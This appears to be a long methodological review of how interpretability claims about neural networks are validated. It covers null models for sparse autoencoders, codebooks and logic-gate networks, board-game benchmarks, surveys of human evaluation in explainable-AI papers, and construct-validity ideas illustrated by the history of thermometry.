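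The noise control helps explain the result. In a randomised model, "candle" still has the same input vector every time it appears, so a latent can learn to detect it. The explanation "the word 'candle'" is then correct and easy to test. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* pointed out that latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to explain.

One reply to the result is that random networks preserve real structure in text, which an autoencoder then correctly finds. Heap and colleagues make this argument with simple mathematics. Suppose a state is a sum of a few items from a long list, written *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the items' directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies the state by random weights *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same few items active. Real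 layers also contain non-linear steps, and in small experiments a random network made even pure noise look fairly sparse, so some of the structure may come from the network's design. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in language models.

The reply supports the labels but not the usual inference that they show what the network learned. A latent that detects "candle" in a random network is a real detector, but it reflects only the text and the network's design.

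### Measures that separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised models differed in how many different tokens their latents respond to. For each latent, they took its strongest examples, calculated the share of its activity on each token, and computed the entropy of those shares. If all the activity is on "candle", the entropy is 0. If it is spread evenly over "candle", "matches", "torch" and "lighter", the entropy is 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. It is more telling when a latent responds to many different tokens and still has an explanation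 that predicts its activity.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by eye for a one-layer model. The researchers made a null model by shuffling the numbers within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall distribution the same. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. Heap and colleagues report that automatic scores also distinguished the trained version of this model from the random one, which fits their own finding for small models.

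Bricken and colleagues also point out that interventions give evidence that the data can't supply. Their autoencoder was trained on activity from the middle of the model, with no information about how the rest of the model used it. When they fixed a latent at a high value, the model produced text that matched the latent's interpretation. Patterns in the training text could explain why the latent responds to certain inputs, but the match between its interpretation and its effects has to come from the model.

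Some scoring methods separate large trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable dimensions in three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50. The random models beat guessing because similar words start with similar vectors, and random layers preserve some of that similarity. The overlap that Heap and colleagues found therefore depends on the scores and models used, so a team using another score has to run its own comparison.

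### Board games as an answer key

In a board game, researchers can check a latent against the true position instead of asking a language model to judge a label. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The lists never show the board, so a model has to infer from the moves that, for example, there is a knight on f3.

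They used two measures. For *coverage*, they took the F1 score of the latent that best detected each fact about the board, then averaged these scores. For *reconstruction*, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicated some fact with at least 95% precision, then used those latents to predict the positions in 1,000 other games. The table gives the best results for where the pieces are. A perfect score is 1.

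| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained models score much higher than the random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and its sparse structure lines up with meaning, so a random network has more meaningful structure to pass on from its input. The difference probably also comes partly from the measures. A latent that responds to a single token gets full credit from an automatic score, but it can't reliably indicate whether a knight that moved to f3 is still there ten moves later.

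Without the probes, a low score for the autoencoder could mean that the model doesn't track the board. The probes read the position almost perfectly, so the information is in the model, and the autoencoder's latents don't capture all of it.

A null model is still needed when the correct answers are known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that when pieces on their starting squares were counted, reconstruction in the chess research reached 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. A latent that only recognises the opening moves could predict that the rooks are still in their corners.

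### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction, which the autoencoder adds to its output when the latent is active. The researchers trained versions with a fixed random decoder, with a fixed random encoder, and with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

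They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. The interpretability test was a form of detection that used 100 passages for each latent. In the probing test, they picked the latent most closely related to a concept, such as positive reviews, and measured how well it predicted that concept. In the editing test, they swapped latents to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

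In the headline results, the baselines scored close to the trained autoencoder, with 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing. But the baseline scores for probing and editing came from different baselines. The table gives each version's results for one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's states that the autoencoder reproduces.

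| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on both probing and editing. Across the designs, layers and models the researchers tested statistically, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

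The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point equals 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a second direction at right angles to it, and training determines the second direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned component to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the good scores don't depend entirely on the loose limit.

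Freezing the decoder is a weak null for the interpretability score, because the score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder controls, and the encoder was still being trained. Freezing the encoder is the better test. With it frozen, only about 30% of latents in one design scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5), but that is still a lot for latents with random input directions. The language model's own states were well organised, and among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with a recognisable topic by luck.

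There is a problem with the editing test. Its score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it would score about 0.5. One frozen autoencoder on the model Llama-3-8B collapsed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527. The small difference between these editing scores mainly shows that neither autoencoder was much use for editing on that model.

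Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful units. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the word "match". They say they are not rejecting autoencoders in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the training several times, and examining the gap on each test separately.

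### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features were all known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each artificial state by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these states. They gave each design the correct settings, 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, which nobody knows for a real model.

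When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. TopK allows a fixed number of active latents for each state, while BatchTopK fixes only the total over a batch of states. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule left it less room to reconstruct the states in some other way.

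They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. The most common appeared in about 6% of states and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. An autoencoder loses very little accuracy by ignoring a feature that appears in 3 states out of a million.

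These results are strong evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without finding the right features. They are weaker evidence about how many features autoencoders miss in language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, while words like "doctor" and "hospital" tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on an artificial benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best.

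It is unclear whether TopK's success transfers to real models. With real states, its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage was an artefact of the artificial data. But they relied on tests they had just found unable to certify meaningful features. If those tests can't detect good features, TopK might be finding more of them in real models without scoring higher. The comparison does show that nobody can currently confirm the advantage outside the artificial setting.

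### Compiled algorithms

A team can go further and plant a whole algorithm in a network. The circuits that Ghoukasian and Kratsios compile into neural networks could serve this purpose, because their proof shows which neurons carry out each gate. A method said to find logic in networks should be able to recover the AND, OR and XOR gates from the weights and activity alone. Researchers know the mechanism of a compiled network in advance, whereas with the 100-state machine and the board games they know only which facts the network needs to track, because training determines how it tracks them.

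A compiled network is about as neatly organized as a network can be, so failing on one would be strong evidence against a method. Success would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the compiler keeps each step in its own small group of neurons and training seldom does. A method that only looks for small isolated groups would do well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones.

The team could make the test harder in steps. It could add a second copy of some gates, so that removing one copy changes nothing, and add neurons that respond to the input but don't affect the output. The answer key would remain exact, and the test would include two of the features that make trained networks difficult to interpret. Further training would make the network more realistic, but the original circuit might no longer describe it, in which case the answer key would be lost. A method should therefore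 have to succeed with planted algorithms before anyone relies on it for a real model.

### Null models for codes

The simplest null for codes is to shuffle their assignments. Researchers take the codes that the network selected for a body of text and reassign them to the words at random. Each code keeps its frequency, so the shuffle corrects for rare codes looking pure by chance, as in the film reviews that Garg and colleagues used.

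However, a plain shuffle is usually too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, explains that every quantity it looked for passed the test easily because these quantities vary smoothly across space and shuffling destroys all smoothness. The same problem arises with text, where a code that only detects the word "entertainment" would also beat a plain shuffle.

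A stricter version shuffles codes only among occurrences of the same word. "Entertainment" then keeps the same set of codes, but they are randomly reassigned among its occurrences across reviews. If a code still appears mostly in negative reviews, the words account for the pattern. If its purity drops, the code depended on something about the context.

Shuffling can't show whether training produced the pattern. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, distinguishes shuffling from comparison with a randomly weighted model, which tests whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, how text is split into tokens, and whatever the researchers fit afterwards. There are at least three such comparisons for codes.

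| Null model | What a clear win over it supports |
|---|---|
| Random codebook on the trained network's states | Training the codebook improved the codes |
| Ordinary clustering of the trained network's states | The codebook found more than the obvious groups |
| Codebook trained on an untrained network's states | The network's training gave the codes something to capture |

The random codebook should have vectors with the same average and spread as the network's states, or most of its codes may never be selected. Even then, its codes may look quite interpretable, because a trained network gives similar words nearby states, and nearby states tend to share a nearest code. The clustering baseline comes from *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of forum notes that compared sparse autoencoders with *k*-means, a standard way of sorting data into groups. This baseline is especially suitable for a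 codebook that selects one code at a time, since *k*-means also represents each state by the nearest entry in a list.

If the codebook is part of the network, as in Tamkin and colleagues' models, researchers can't just replace it with a random one, because the later layers depend on its vectors. They could instead fix a random codebook at the start and train the rest of the network around it. But this would not be a null model for the claim that codes have meanings, because the network could learn to move its states about fire towards one of the random vectors, and that code would then stand for fire as well as any other. The right comparison for that claim is a completely untrained network.

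### Null models for gates

The wiring in Petersen and colleagues' original design is already random, so a null model only needs to randomise what each gate computes. The simplest way is to shuffle the gate types within each layer, which preserves the number of ANDs, XORs and constants but changes their positions. This follows the same logic as Bricken and colleagues' shuffled weights.

The shuffled network would classify digits badly, which might make the comparison look unfair. Researchers can therefore train a new output layer for it that gives each of the last gates a weight for each digit. They should give the trained network the same kind of output layer, or the null model will have an advantage. If the shuffled network then classifies digits almost as well as the trained one, most of the useful learning is in the output layer, and the gates mainly supply many different pixel combinations.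 Some of these will deserve labels by accident. For example, an AND of two pixels on the left edge of the image will be on for many digits with a stroke there, whether or not training produced it.

Suppose a team finds convincing labels for 30% of the gates in its trained network. It repeats the whole labelling procedure on 20 shuffled networks, and the share ranges from 18% to 31%, with only one network at or above 30%. The *p*-value is (1 + 1)/21, or about 0.095, so the labels are weak evidence that training produced meaningful gates. Each repetition has to include the search for labels, because a long enough search can turn up some convincing labels in almost any network.

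A stricter comparison uses a gate network trained on a different task. *PhysSAE* compares each network with untrained networks and with networks that had learned other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from those networks. A team that claims to have found a "loop detector" could train another network to tell shoes from shirts, then show it handwritten digits. If loop detectors are just as common in that network, they may result from learning to handle images of any kind.

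These comparisons matter for claims that a gate represents something or that training put it there for a reason. They have no bearing on the claim that each gate computes a readable operation. An AND gate is still an AND gate in the shuffled network, and anyone can check its truth table without a null model.

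## How papers usually support the claim

Papers that call a model interpretable often offer much weaker evidence than a comparison with a null model. Some rely on the model's design or on a few examples, and only a minority include tests with people.

### From the design to a human test

The weakest evidence papers offer is the name of the architecture. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found that some researchers skip quantitative tests because they consider their model's design inherently interpretable. The design establishes what kinds of parts the model has, but not how many there are or what they mean. The Boolean certificates described earlier don't establish these either.

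A few examples show what an explanation looks like, but researchers can pick the best ones, and even a convincing example can mislead. Nauta and colleagues describe research by Adebayo and others on heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led to a model's decision. Some heatmaps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in any picture without access to the model. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may wrongly conclude that the model based its decision on the bird.

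A proxy, such as the number of gates or the share of latents that are inactive, covers the whole model and allows comparisons, but it doesn't test whether people find the smaller or sparser model easier to understand. An automatic score tests whether an explanation predicts a unit's activity, but untrained networks can also score well.

An intervention can show that a unit affects the output, but Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list what common interventions leave untested. Suppose researchers switch on a latent from a sparse autoencoder and the model starts writing about football. The latent evidently influences the output, but a different autoencoder might have divided the same internal state into different latents. Lin and Liu cite research by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Conversely, if switching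 off a neuron changes nothing, the information may still be in the model, spread over many neurons.

Only a test with human participants measures whether people understand the model or can use an explanation of it. But people can learn to use an explanation that misdescribes the model, so testing a claim about the model's mechanism still requires intervening on the model.

### What the surveys counted

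Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining or interpreting models. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Some papers had both. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

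Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two of them. One of the most popular was coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. Coherence is close to plausibility, so a paper can report quantitative results without any evidence that its explanations are faithful.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a much lower rate of human testing. Their search of Scopus, a large research database, returned 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers discarded 16 of these as off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

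That percentage is probably far too low. The published search looks for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" isn't on the list, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not match. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Nauta and colleagues got their 22% by reading the papers, but they read only papers from leading conferences. Neither figure reliably describes the whole field, but human testing is the exception by both measures, as it was in the 25 temporal-logic papers that Siu and colleagues reviewed.

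Suh and colleagues read 237 papers whose titles or abstracts used the vocabulary of human testing, and 109 of them (46%) contained no such test. Some of these argued that a method explainable by design doesn't need one. Of the 128 that did involve people, 13 didn't report how many participants they had. Some simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as ones with grammatical errors.

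Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers on the internal mechanisms of neural networks had a section setting out the assumptions behind their causal claims. None did, and eight relied at least partly on a score instead. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the count can't be generalised. They report the same absence in a larger group of 30, but the people who assessed those papers read only titles and abstracts, which seldom show what sections a paper has.

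### Two papers on logic gate networks

Two Princeton papers show what this evidence looks like for networks of logic gates. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) introduced gate networks that learn their wiring as well as their gates. The network first turns each measurement into yes-or-no answers, such as whether an enzyme level is above 40, and gates combine these answers. The gates and inputs connected to each possible verdict add points to it, and the network chooses the verdict with the most points. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (November 2026) makes such networks more accurate by training them to imitate a conventional neural network. Both papers use the same 20 datasets, many of them medical.

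In the table, an operation is one step of the calculation for a single case, such as a comparison or a gate.

| | Yue and Jha | *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The networks are "interpretable by nature" | The new network "retains the interpretability" of the original kind |
| Evidence | Drawings of three networks | One patient's result traced through one network |
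| Inputs used by the networks shown | 10, 6 and 5 | 4 |
| Operations per case | 120, 48 and 39 (averages for those datasets) | 22 |
| Most operations for any dataset | 422 (average) | 1,908 |
| Readers other than the authors | None reported | None reported |

The examples tend to be small networks. Yue and Jha illustrate networks for three conditions, including liver disease, for which their networks were on average the smallest for any of the 20 datasets. The hepatitis network in the later paper appears to be the smallest of five versions, while the most accurate needed 61 operations. Small networks are easier to print, but a reader who sees only these may expect the others to be as easy to follow. Networks for images can be far larger. Petersen and colleagues built one with 61 million gates for small photographs.

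If small size were enough to make a model interpretable, Yue and Jha's results would favour decision trees. For liver disease, an ordinary decision tree needed 2 operations on average, while their network needed 39. Their networks were more accurate overall, with an average rank of 2.3 among eight methods, compared with 6.1 for decision trees. Accuracy is a good reason to use the networks, but it is separate from interpretability.

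The later paper argues that its networks stay interpretable because they keep the same architecture and no longer need the conventional network after training. This argument holds for the kinds of parts in the networks, but not for how many there are. On an eye-movement dataset, one version of the method raised the number of operations from 392 to 1,908.

An outside reader might have added to the paper's explanation of the traced patient. The hepatitis network gave this patient 8 points for "disease" and 7 for "healthy". The paper traces the "disease" points to five conditions on the levels of three enzymes in the blood, ALP, AST and GGT. Two of the conditions are redundant, since a level above 40.62 is also above 40.16. The remaining three are an ALP above 40.62, an AST of at most 55.09 and a GGT of at most 36.22.

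Liver disease tends to raise these enzymes, so many healthy adults meet all three conditions. The conditions alone therefore can't explain what set this patient apart. The explanation leaves out why "healthy" received only 7 points, which would presumably show the difference. The trace may be accurate, but a doctor would probably have asked why such ordinary results counted towards disease.

### Three scientific standards

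In May 2026, Lee and colleagues rated four families of interpretability methods by applying three standards to their claims. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and slightly different data. It is predictive if researchers can use it to forecast correctly what the model will do in new conditions.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
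|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have named, then use them to reach an answer. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, so claims about the model are falsifiable, but the concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. Explanations based on attention show which parts of the input a model gives most weight to, and often describe its behaviour without making a prediction that could prove false. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder latent associated with refusing requests. Researchers found it using chat conversations, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

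The ratings are expert judgements with no stated scoring procedure, so another group might rate some of the methods differently. The standards are still useful for gate networks. The claim "this unit computes AND" meets them well, because anyone can check the truth table and get the same result. But the claim that a whole network is interpretable can't be falsified until someone specifies what a reader should be able to do with it.

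### Checklists and disclosure

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms, then turn what they learned into guidelines.

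One example is a ten-item checklist for claims that a small circuit carries out a task. A language model reads the written explanation and marks each item for which it finds evidence. The items include whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, whether its parts are necessary, and whether the researchers used null models and new data.

The one explanation tested, a toy example, passed eight items but failed the items on repeating the analysis from different random starting points and exploring ties. A tie can arise when researchers shrink a circuit by removing one part at a time. Two parts may look equally dispensable, and the final circuit can depend on which one they remove first.

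Passing an item means only that the explanation contains the right kind of evidence, and Lan and colleagues themselves warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They imagine an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study looks careful, but it judges each component by how much it raises the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose a component raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 0.3 to 0.45. The odds between the two answers are still 2 to 3, so the component hasn't helped the model choose between them. The ten-item checklist would not catch this mistake.

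Lin and Liu propose a reporting standard for causal claims. A paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. It should then list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For example, a team claiming that its network uses one group of gates to recognise the digit 8 would have to state that no other group does the same job. It could test this by switching the group off and checking whether the network still recognises 8s.

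Suh and colleagues and Lan and colleagues are concerned with different claims, so their views on human testing conflict less than they seem to. Suh and colleagues call it the gold standard, while Lan and colleagues count it as a red flag if a study relies mainly on subjective human scoring. People's opinions are poor evidence that a circuit is correct, but showing that people understand the circuit requires more than intervening on it. Human tests can also avoid much of the subjectivity by using tasks with right and wrong answers.

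### Why weak evidence persists

Testing with people costs money, and experts are hard to recruit. Suh and colleagues found a number of studies with only two or three experts. Nauta and colleagues also report arguments for delaying user tests. Testing an idea before it is mature can lead researchers to abandon it even if it is good, and users may prefer a simple explanation that matches their expectations to a more accurate one.

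Papers can easily leave out evidence of interpretability because there is no shared benchmark for it. Yue and Jha compare eight methods on 20 datasets for accuracy, number of operations and storage, because each has an accepted measure, but they support their claim of interpretability with a paragraph and three drawings.

Reviewers tolerate anecdotal evidence. Leading conferences had accepted all 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues counted, including the third that had no other kind of evidence. Awareness of the problem may not be enough to change practice. In 2017, Miller and colleagues complained about the lack of human testing, but 5 of the 11 papers in Suh and colleagues' sample that cited them had no human evaluation. Suh and colleagues want reviewers to object more often. Lan and colleagues point to weak incentives, since checking other people's work takes time and earns little prestige.

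A reasonable defence of some papers with weak evidence is that interpretability is only a secondary aim. Petersen and colleagues wanted fast networks, and the distillation paper is mainly about accuracy, which it measures on all 20 datasets. Demanding a human study from every such paper would be excessive. But a paper can instead make a smaller claim that readers can verify, for example that its network is a formula with a stated number of gates. Lin and Liu allow for this, since their standard doesn't apply to papers that only describe what they found. The defence is less convincing for Yue and Jha, who put "interpretable" in their title and present interpretability as being as important as accuracy.

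## Whether validation needs an agreed measure

Better evidence would not satisfy a sceptic who thinks the real obstacle is the missing measure. The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Validating a claim requires a way to tell whether it is true.
2. For a claim that a model is interpretable, that way must be an agreed measure of interpretability.
3. No such measure exists.
4. So nobody can validate a claim that a model is interpretable.

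Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, because the conclusion follows from them. The first premise is hard to dispute if "a way to tell" includes evidence that makes the claim more or less likely. If the phrase meant conclusive proof, hardly any scientific claim would meet that standard. The second premise is the weakest.

### Replacing the vague claim

Suppose a hospital's researchers call their circuit for flagging high-risk patients interpretable. When someone asks what they mean, they offer three claims:

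- Doctors who read the circuit can predict its decision for at least 90% of new patients.
- A particular gate carries the fact "diabetic and over sixty", so copying its value from one patient's run into another's will change the decision as the description implies.
- Doctors who have the circuit find more of its mistakes than doctors who don't.

The first claim is about prediction, the second about intervention and the third about use. The researchers can test each one separately, and each could turn out false. They do not need a scale of interpretability for any of the tests, just as a doctor does not need a unit of health to establish that a patient has no fever and can climb stairs.

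The sceptic can answer that the researchers have validated something narrower than their original claim. That is true, and they should have made the narrower claim from the start. Anyone who thinks the circuit could pass every such test and still not be interpretable should be able to say what a reader still can't do with it, and their answer would suggest another test.

The sceptic also complains that papers become impossible to compare if each one tests its own claims. This is a real problem, though shared tests reduce it. Two laboratories could test their models with the same doctors and the same patients. Suppose doctors predict 90% of model A's decisions and 80% of model B's, but correctly say which changes would alter a decision 60% of the time for A and 75% for B. If the two tests are weighted equally, B scores 77.5 and A scores 75, but if prediction counts double, A scores 80 and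 B scores 78.3. A hospital that knows what it needs the model for can choose the weights, but a reader can't determine from these figures which model is more interpretable overall. So the second premise is roughly right about overall rankings but wrong about most other claims.

### Evidence without a gold standard

Psychologists have long studied properties, such as intelligence and anxiety, that have no gold standard to check a test against. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate tests of such properties, an approach called construct validity. Researchers state what the property should be related to, then check whether the test's scores show those relations. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) stresses that, on this view, validation is a continuing process rather than something done once.

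Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations a nomological network, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that tests of language models need one. A network for interpretability might start with the expectation that people can predict a small circuit's behavior better than that of a large one of the same kind, and a circuit's behavior better with its real input names than with the names shuffled. A measure of what a model learned in training should also give trained models higher scores than random ones. Automatic scores that did not separate the two failed a test of this sort, even though there was no agreed measure to compare them with.

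In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a way to organise the evidence. Researchers measure at least two properties by at least two methods and correlate all the results. Suppose a team tests how well the labels of 40 codes predict activity and how well they predict the effects of interventions. It runs each test once with people and once with a language model. The correlations in the table are invented.

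| Comparison across the 40 codes | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different properties, same method | 0.3 | 0.7 |

It is reassuring if people and the language model rank labels similarly by how well they predict activity, and that ranking differs from the one for interventions. A code's score depending mainly on who judged it is more worrying, and this might happen if the language model gives long labels higher scores whatever the question.

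Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied this method to 200 neurons and sparse autoencoder latents from a small language model. They measured faithfulness by altering the model's state along a unit's direction and recording how much the output changed. They measured readability by whether the words most strongly associated with the unit had similar meanings, and also had three people rate it from 1 to 5.

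They first checked whether each measure gave stable results and dropped four that didn't, including a score based on a language model's predictions of activity. Among the rest, the faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures. This pattern, which Campbell and Fiske hoped for, supports treating faithfulness and readability separately.

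It is weaker evidence that the faithfulness measures capture faithfulness. They agreed more when they altered the state or compared the outputs in the same way, so part of the 0.5 comes from shared methods. They also involve no explanation of the unit, so a unit's label could be wrong even if the unit has a large effect on the output. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) notes that, in general, the correlations can indicate how many properties a group of measures captures, but not which ones.

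Dropping the language-model score may have been too strict. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of what activates a unit was 0.54, almost the same as the best replacement's 0.56. Averaging several runs might have made it stable enough to keep. However, its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09 for the words a unit makes the model produce.

Questionnaires can fail in the opposite way. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people to compare two kinds of explanation for why a review might be fake, one written in sentences and one that highlighted words. Each scale in its questionnaire was internally consistent, with reliability between 0.71 and 0.88. But answers were often nearly as closely related across scales as within them. Participants may have been reporting the same overall impression of the explanations on several scales.

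Disagreement between measures is harder to interpret. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out that if nobody has validated any of the measures, a low correlation between them may mean that one is faulty or that they capture different aspects of the same thing. To tell which, researchers need a case with a known answer, such as a compiled circuit.

### What thermometers suggest

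Physics offers a more encouraging precedent. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature without a correct thermometer to start from. The problem seemed circular, because they had to know the temperature to check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, and they needed a thermometer to know the temperature.

Scientists escaped this circularity gradually. People could feel that some things were hotter than others, and the readings of early instruments without a numbered scale mostly matched what they felt. People could then use the instruments to correct their sense of temperature. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument gives the same reading for both. Scientists next looked for fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but found that it varied with the vessel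 and other conditions. They had to refine the fixed points using the thermometers that the fixed points were supposed to calibrate.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature theoretically, in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which may then correct the first.

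Interpretability research has taken some similar steps. Researchers judged by eye which units were interpretable, built automatic scores that agreed with those judgements, and then used controls to expose errors in both. They can also run a direct counterpart of Regnault's test by repeating an automatic score with another sample of passages and checking whether each latent's score stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the score often changes.

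Measurement also changed the concept of hotness. In the 18th century, the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same, which showed that heat and temperature are different quantities. "Interpretable" may also cover two things that need separate measures: how well people can predict a model's behavior and how accurately an explanation describes its mechanism.

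The analogy with temperature fails in three ways. Temperature is a property of the water alone, but interpretability also depends on the reader, so a circuit can be clear to an engineer and obscure to a doctor. Thomson also had a physical theory that connected temperature with work and heat, while interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of what makes a model understandable. Finally, models, unlike water, are trained to get good scores, which can break the connection between a score and the property it once tracked. The history of temperature shows that measurement can begin without an agreed standard, but it doesn't guarantee that one will emerge for interpretability.

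### The Standard Interpretable Model

The sceptic's third premise, that there is no agreed measure, is still true, but several groups have proposed one. The most ambitious proposal is the Standard Interpretable Model of Barbiero and colleagues. It starts from a description of the intended user and derives mathematical conditions from it. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to reason, there are three:

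- *Concept alignment.* If the user judges that an object has become rounder or redder, the model's score for that concept must rise. The size of the rise doesn't matter.
- *Dependence on concepts.* A change that leaves all the shared concepts the same must leave the output the same. If turning an apple upside down affects neither its size nor its roundness, it must not affect the model's prediction.
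- *Tractable combination.* The model must combine concepts in a way that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

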